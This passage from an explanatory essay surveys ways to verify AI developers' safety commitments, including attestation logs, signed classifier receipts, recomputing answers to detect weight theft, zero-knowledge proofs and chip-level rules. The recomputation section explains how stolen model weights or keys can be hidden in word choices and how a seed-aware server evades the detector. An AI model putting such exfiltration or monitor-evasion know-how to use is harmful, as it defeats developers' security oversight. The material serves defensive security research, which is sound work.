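Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, announced in 2024, is a working system built on similar principles. It protects users' data when an AI request is too demanding for their phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running approved software can read it, and it checks a public append-only log to find out which software is approved.

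Apple can add entries to this log but can't remove or change one without detection. Such logs typically combine the hashes of all their entries, pair by pair, into a single summary hash, so altering an old entry would change the summary. Checking that one entry belongs to a log of a million takes about 20 hashes. Outsiders need to compare the summaries they receive, because a dishonest operator could otherwise show different logs to different people.

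Apple also left remote login and general-purpose logging out of these servers, so even an administrator dealing with an outage has no override. This looks like a candidate for "enforced" on the enforcement scale, since the user's phone blocks the request and no single employee can switch the check off.

Apple as a whole has more power than any one employee. It writes the phone's software. It also effectively owns the attestation keys, according to *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security firm Trail of Bits. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a log entry, so a program could run for that long before researchers can inspect it.

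In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres and Nvidia's chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that attestation of components that could leak user data now depends on keys from at least two independent vendors, so one hacked or dishonest vendor should not be able to forge it alone. A second append-only record lists all the hardware in the system. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google also built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect that layer too. In July, InfoQ (2026) described the rollout as a preview, with an updated security guide still to come.

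An AI developer could use the same kind of log for release approvals, changes to its framework and exemptions from its classifiers. If Anthropic's software had required a public log entry before exempting any traffic, the exemption for its feedback platforms would have been visible from May 2025. Somebody would still have had to read the entry and understand it. A log also can't show anything about a system that never writes to it.

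### Receipts from a classifier

A more direct way to check a classifier's coverage is to require a signed receipt for every answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built to do this for AI agents. The agent's answers must pass through a guardrail, such as a safety classifier, that runs inside a protected area of the hardware. The hardware then signs a statement that includes the guardrail's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. Anyone with the statement can check it offline in about five milliseconds.

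The team tried to cheat by changing the guardrail's code 10 times, the receipt 100 times and the answer 100 times. Verification caught every attempt.

Running inside the protected area made the agent and its guardrails 25% to 38% slower, and each receipt took another tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, mainly because the protected area needed a machine with more memory. That ratio is probably a poor guide to a frontier developer's costs, because the comparison was with a one-cent-an-hour server that sent its requests to an outside model, and a frontier developer already rents or owns far larger machines.

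Receipts would support commitments to screen dangerous requests. An auditor could find gaps in the screening by testing each route to the model and checking which answers came back without a receipt. Better still, the gateway that delivers answers could block any that lack one.

A receipt proves only that the classifier ran. Jin and colleagues found that the safety classifier they tested caught just 54% of unsafe content, and they warn developers not to advertise receipts as proof of safety. Their system also requires the classifier to be public, so attackers can practise against it. A frontier developer could instead publish only the classifier's hash and let an auditor examine the classifier in private, but then the public would have to trust the auditor's opinion.

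### Recomputing a sample of answers

An attacker who takes over a server can steal the model's weights by hiding them in the answers the server sends to customers. At many points in a sentence, several next words are plausible, and the attacker can encode the weights in the choice of words. A limit on outbound data slows this down but can't stop it, because the server has to send answers.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check based on the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. If the company records the seed, a second, isolated server can rerun a random sample of requests and should get almost the same words. Checking an answer takes less server time than writing it, because the second server can process all the words at once.

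The match isn't perfect because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on their workload. An attacker can hide data in these differences, but on one model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what an attacker could otherwise send. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this would extend the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

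Deciding when to raise an alarm was harder. Even if only one word in 10,000 from an honest server looks dangerous, a 500-word answer has about a 5% chance of containing such a word, so a busy service would constantly raise false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a simple version of the 2025 rule that raised an alarm at the first word that looked dangerous. It flagged nearly every honest stream of 250 answers and missed every attack by a server that didn't know the seed.

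Their replacement accumulates evidence across answers. It starts with a score of 1, which rises after a suspicious answer and can fall after a normal one. The team set the size of these changes so that an honest server's score isn't expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however long the monitoring continues. Allowing another 0.5% for calibration errors brings the total false-alarm risk to 1%.

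The new method caught every simulated attack by a server that didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A server that knew the seed could better avoid detection by hiding data only where two words were almost tied. On one of the four models, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues never detected this attack within 250 answers, even when it leaked 0.03 bits per token.

That rate is too slow to steal a large model. At a million tokens per second, stealing one terabyte would take more than eight years, compared with under three days for a thief who could use the whole connection. But a thief could steal a 256-bit password or encryption key in about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen answers.

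Recomputation would support weight-security commitments, but it counts as detection because people must respond to the alarm. It could also help show that customers are getting the model the company tested and approved. It depends on a complete log, a trustworthy second server and a sample the attacker can't predict, and it covers only data hidden in answers. The experiments used fairly small open models. A researcher on both papers works at Anthropic, but neither paper reports that the company runs the method on its own traffic.

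### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. In principle, a developer could publish the hash of its weights and then prove that a particular answer came from those weights and passed a particular classifier, while keeping the weights and the classifier secret. An outsider would need to trust only the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, not a chip maker.

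Computing time is the main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs to verify a model's output. Rinberg and colleagues cite hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Even at 100 seconds per token, proving a 300-token answer would take more than eight hours. For now, zero-knowledge proofs make more sense for small calculations. For example, a company could prove that two different authorised officers had signed a release without revealing which two.

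Such a proof covers only the calculation it describes. It wouldn't show that the classifier worked well, or that no other server was giving out unscreened answers.

### Rules built into chips

Attestation reports what software a chip is running. Some researchers also want chips to enforce rules or keep signed records of how they are used. A chip might count the calculations it performs, stop working without a current licence, or help prove roughly where it is. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a message to the chip and its reply make the round trip from a computer at a known location within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of that computer.

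Signed usage records would be most useful for commitments to pause, because outsiders could examine the records. They wouldn't cover chips missing from the inventory, and training may be hard to distinguish from other heavy use. A licence that can switch chips off gives a great deal of power to its issuer and to anyone who steals the issuer's key.

Most of these ideas are still proposals, so their costs are estimates. But today's chips already contain the signing keys that usage records would need.

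### Where secure hardware fails

Attestation depends on hardware, which has a long record of flaws. Attackers may infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use, tamper with it physically, or exploit mistakes in the low-level software that isolates the protected area. They can also interfere with equipment before it reaches the data centre. The most damaging failure would be the theft of a signing key high in the chain of trust, because the thief could produce valid-looking statements about software that no server was running.

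Attestation can also mislead customers even when it is accurate. *Is private inference real yet?*, a May 2026 review of small providers, found that one provider's measured software included a way for its operator to log in. The hardware would have reported this software correctly, so a customer who checked only that the hashes matched would not have learned about the login.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an experiment in which a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. Afterwards, a large reseller disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs only on secure hardware. Data can leak before it reaches the protected area or after it leaves, so this doesn't establish that the hardware failed. But customers presumably care more about the leak than about which component caused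 it.

### What developers use today

By December 2025, Apple, Google and Meta were running private AI clouds based on these methods, according to the blog post *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. OpenAI began testing its own version with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). Cohere added encryption to a product it already sells and plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check it, as reported in Kerner's *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026).

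With each of these systems, the provider promises customers that it can't read their data. None of the announcements links the technology to a commitment in a frontier safety framework.

| Method | Commitment it could support | Known production use by frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Only approved software can decrypt the weights | Google and Meta, for users' privacy |
| Public append-only log | Exemptions and approvals leave a lasting record | None for safety commitments; Apple logs its server software |
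| Classifier receipts | Every answer passes through the classifier | None |
| Recomputing answers | Stolen weights can't leave quickly in answers | None |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The approved model and classifier produced an answer | None |
| Rules built into chips | Training stays paused | None |

Private inference could weaken one existing safeguard. Anthropic has caught attacks by comparing many conversations after the fact, which a company can't do with conversations it can't read. OpenAI's answer is to have software review the sealed conversations for safety without showing them to staff. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team responsible for this infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that attestation can strengthen both privacy and safety because it can show outsiders exactly what the review software does. That seems right for automated checks, but it is less clear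 how staff would investigate an unfamiliar attack or hear a banned customer's appeal without seeing the conversation. Tetali lists incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems.

### Proving small programs correct

Many of these methods work only if nobody has broken a small program, such as the one that decides whether to release a key. Anderson wanted such mechanisms to be simple enough to verify completely, but verification has usually taken too much work. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system kernel.

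AI is making formal software verification much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A computer checks every step, so nobody has to read them.

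The proofs establish that programs won't crash or misuse memory under certain conditions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. A real chip could behave differently from the model, and a program that never crashes can still make the wrong decision.

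Even so, these properties are useful for a security mechanism. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say one way an attacker could take over a protected program is through bugs in how it reads incoming data, and proofs about memory errors can rule out many of these bugs. A developer could prove more about a release gate, because "no server loads a model without two valid signatures" is precise enough to state as a theorem. Proving that "no dangerous answer gets past the classifier" would first require a mathematical definition of a dangerous answer.
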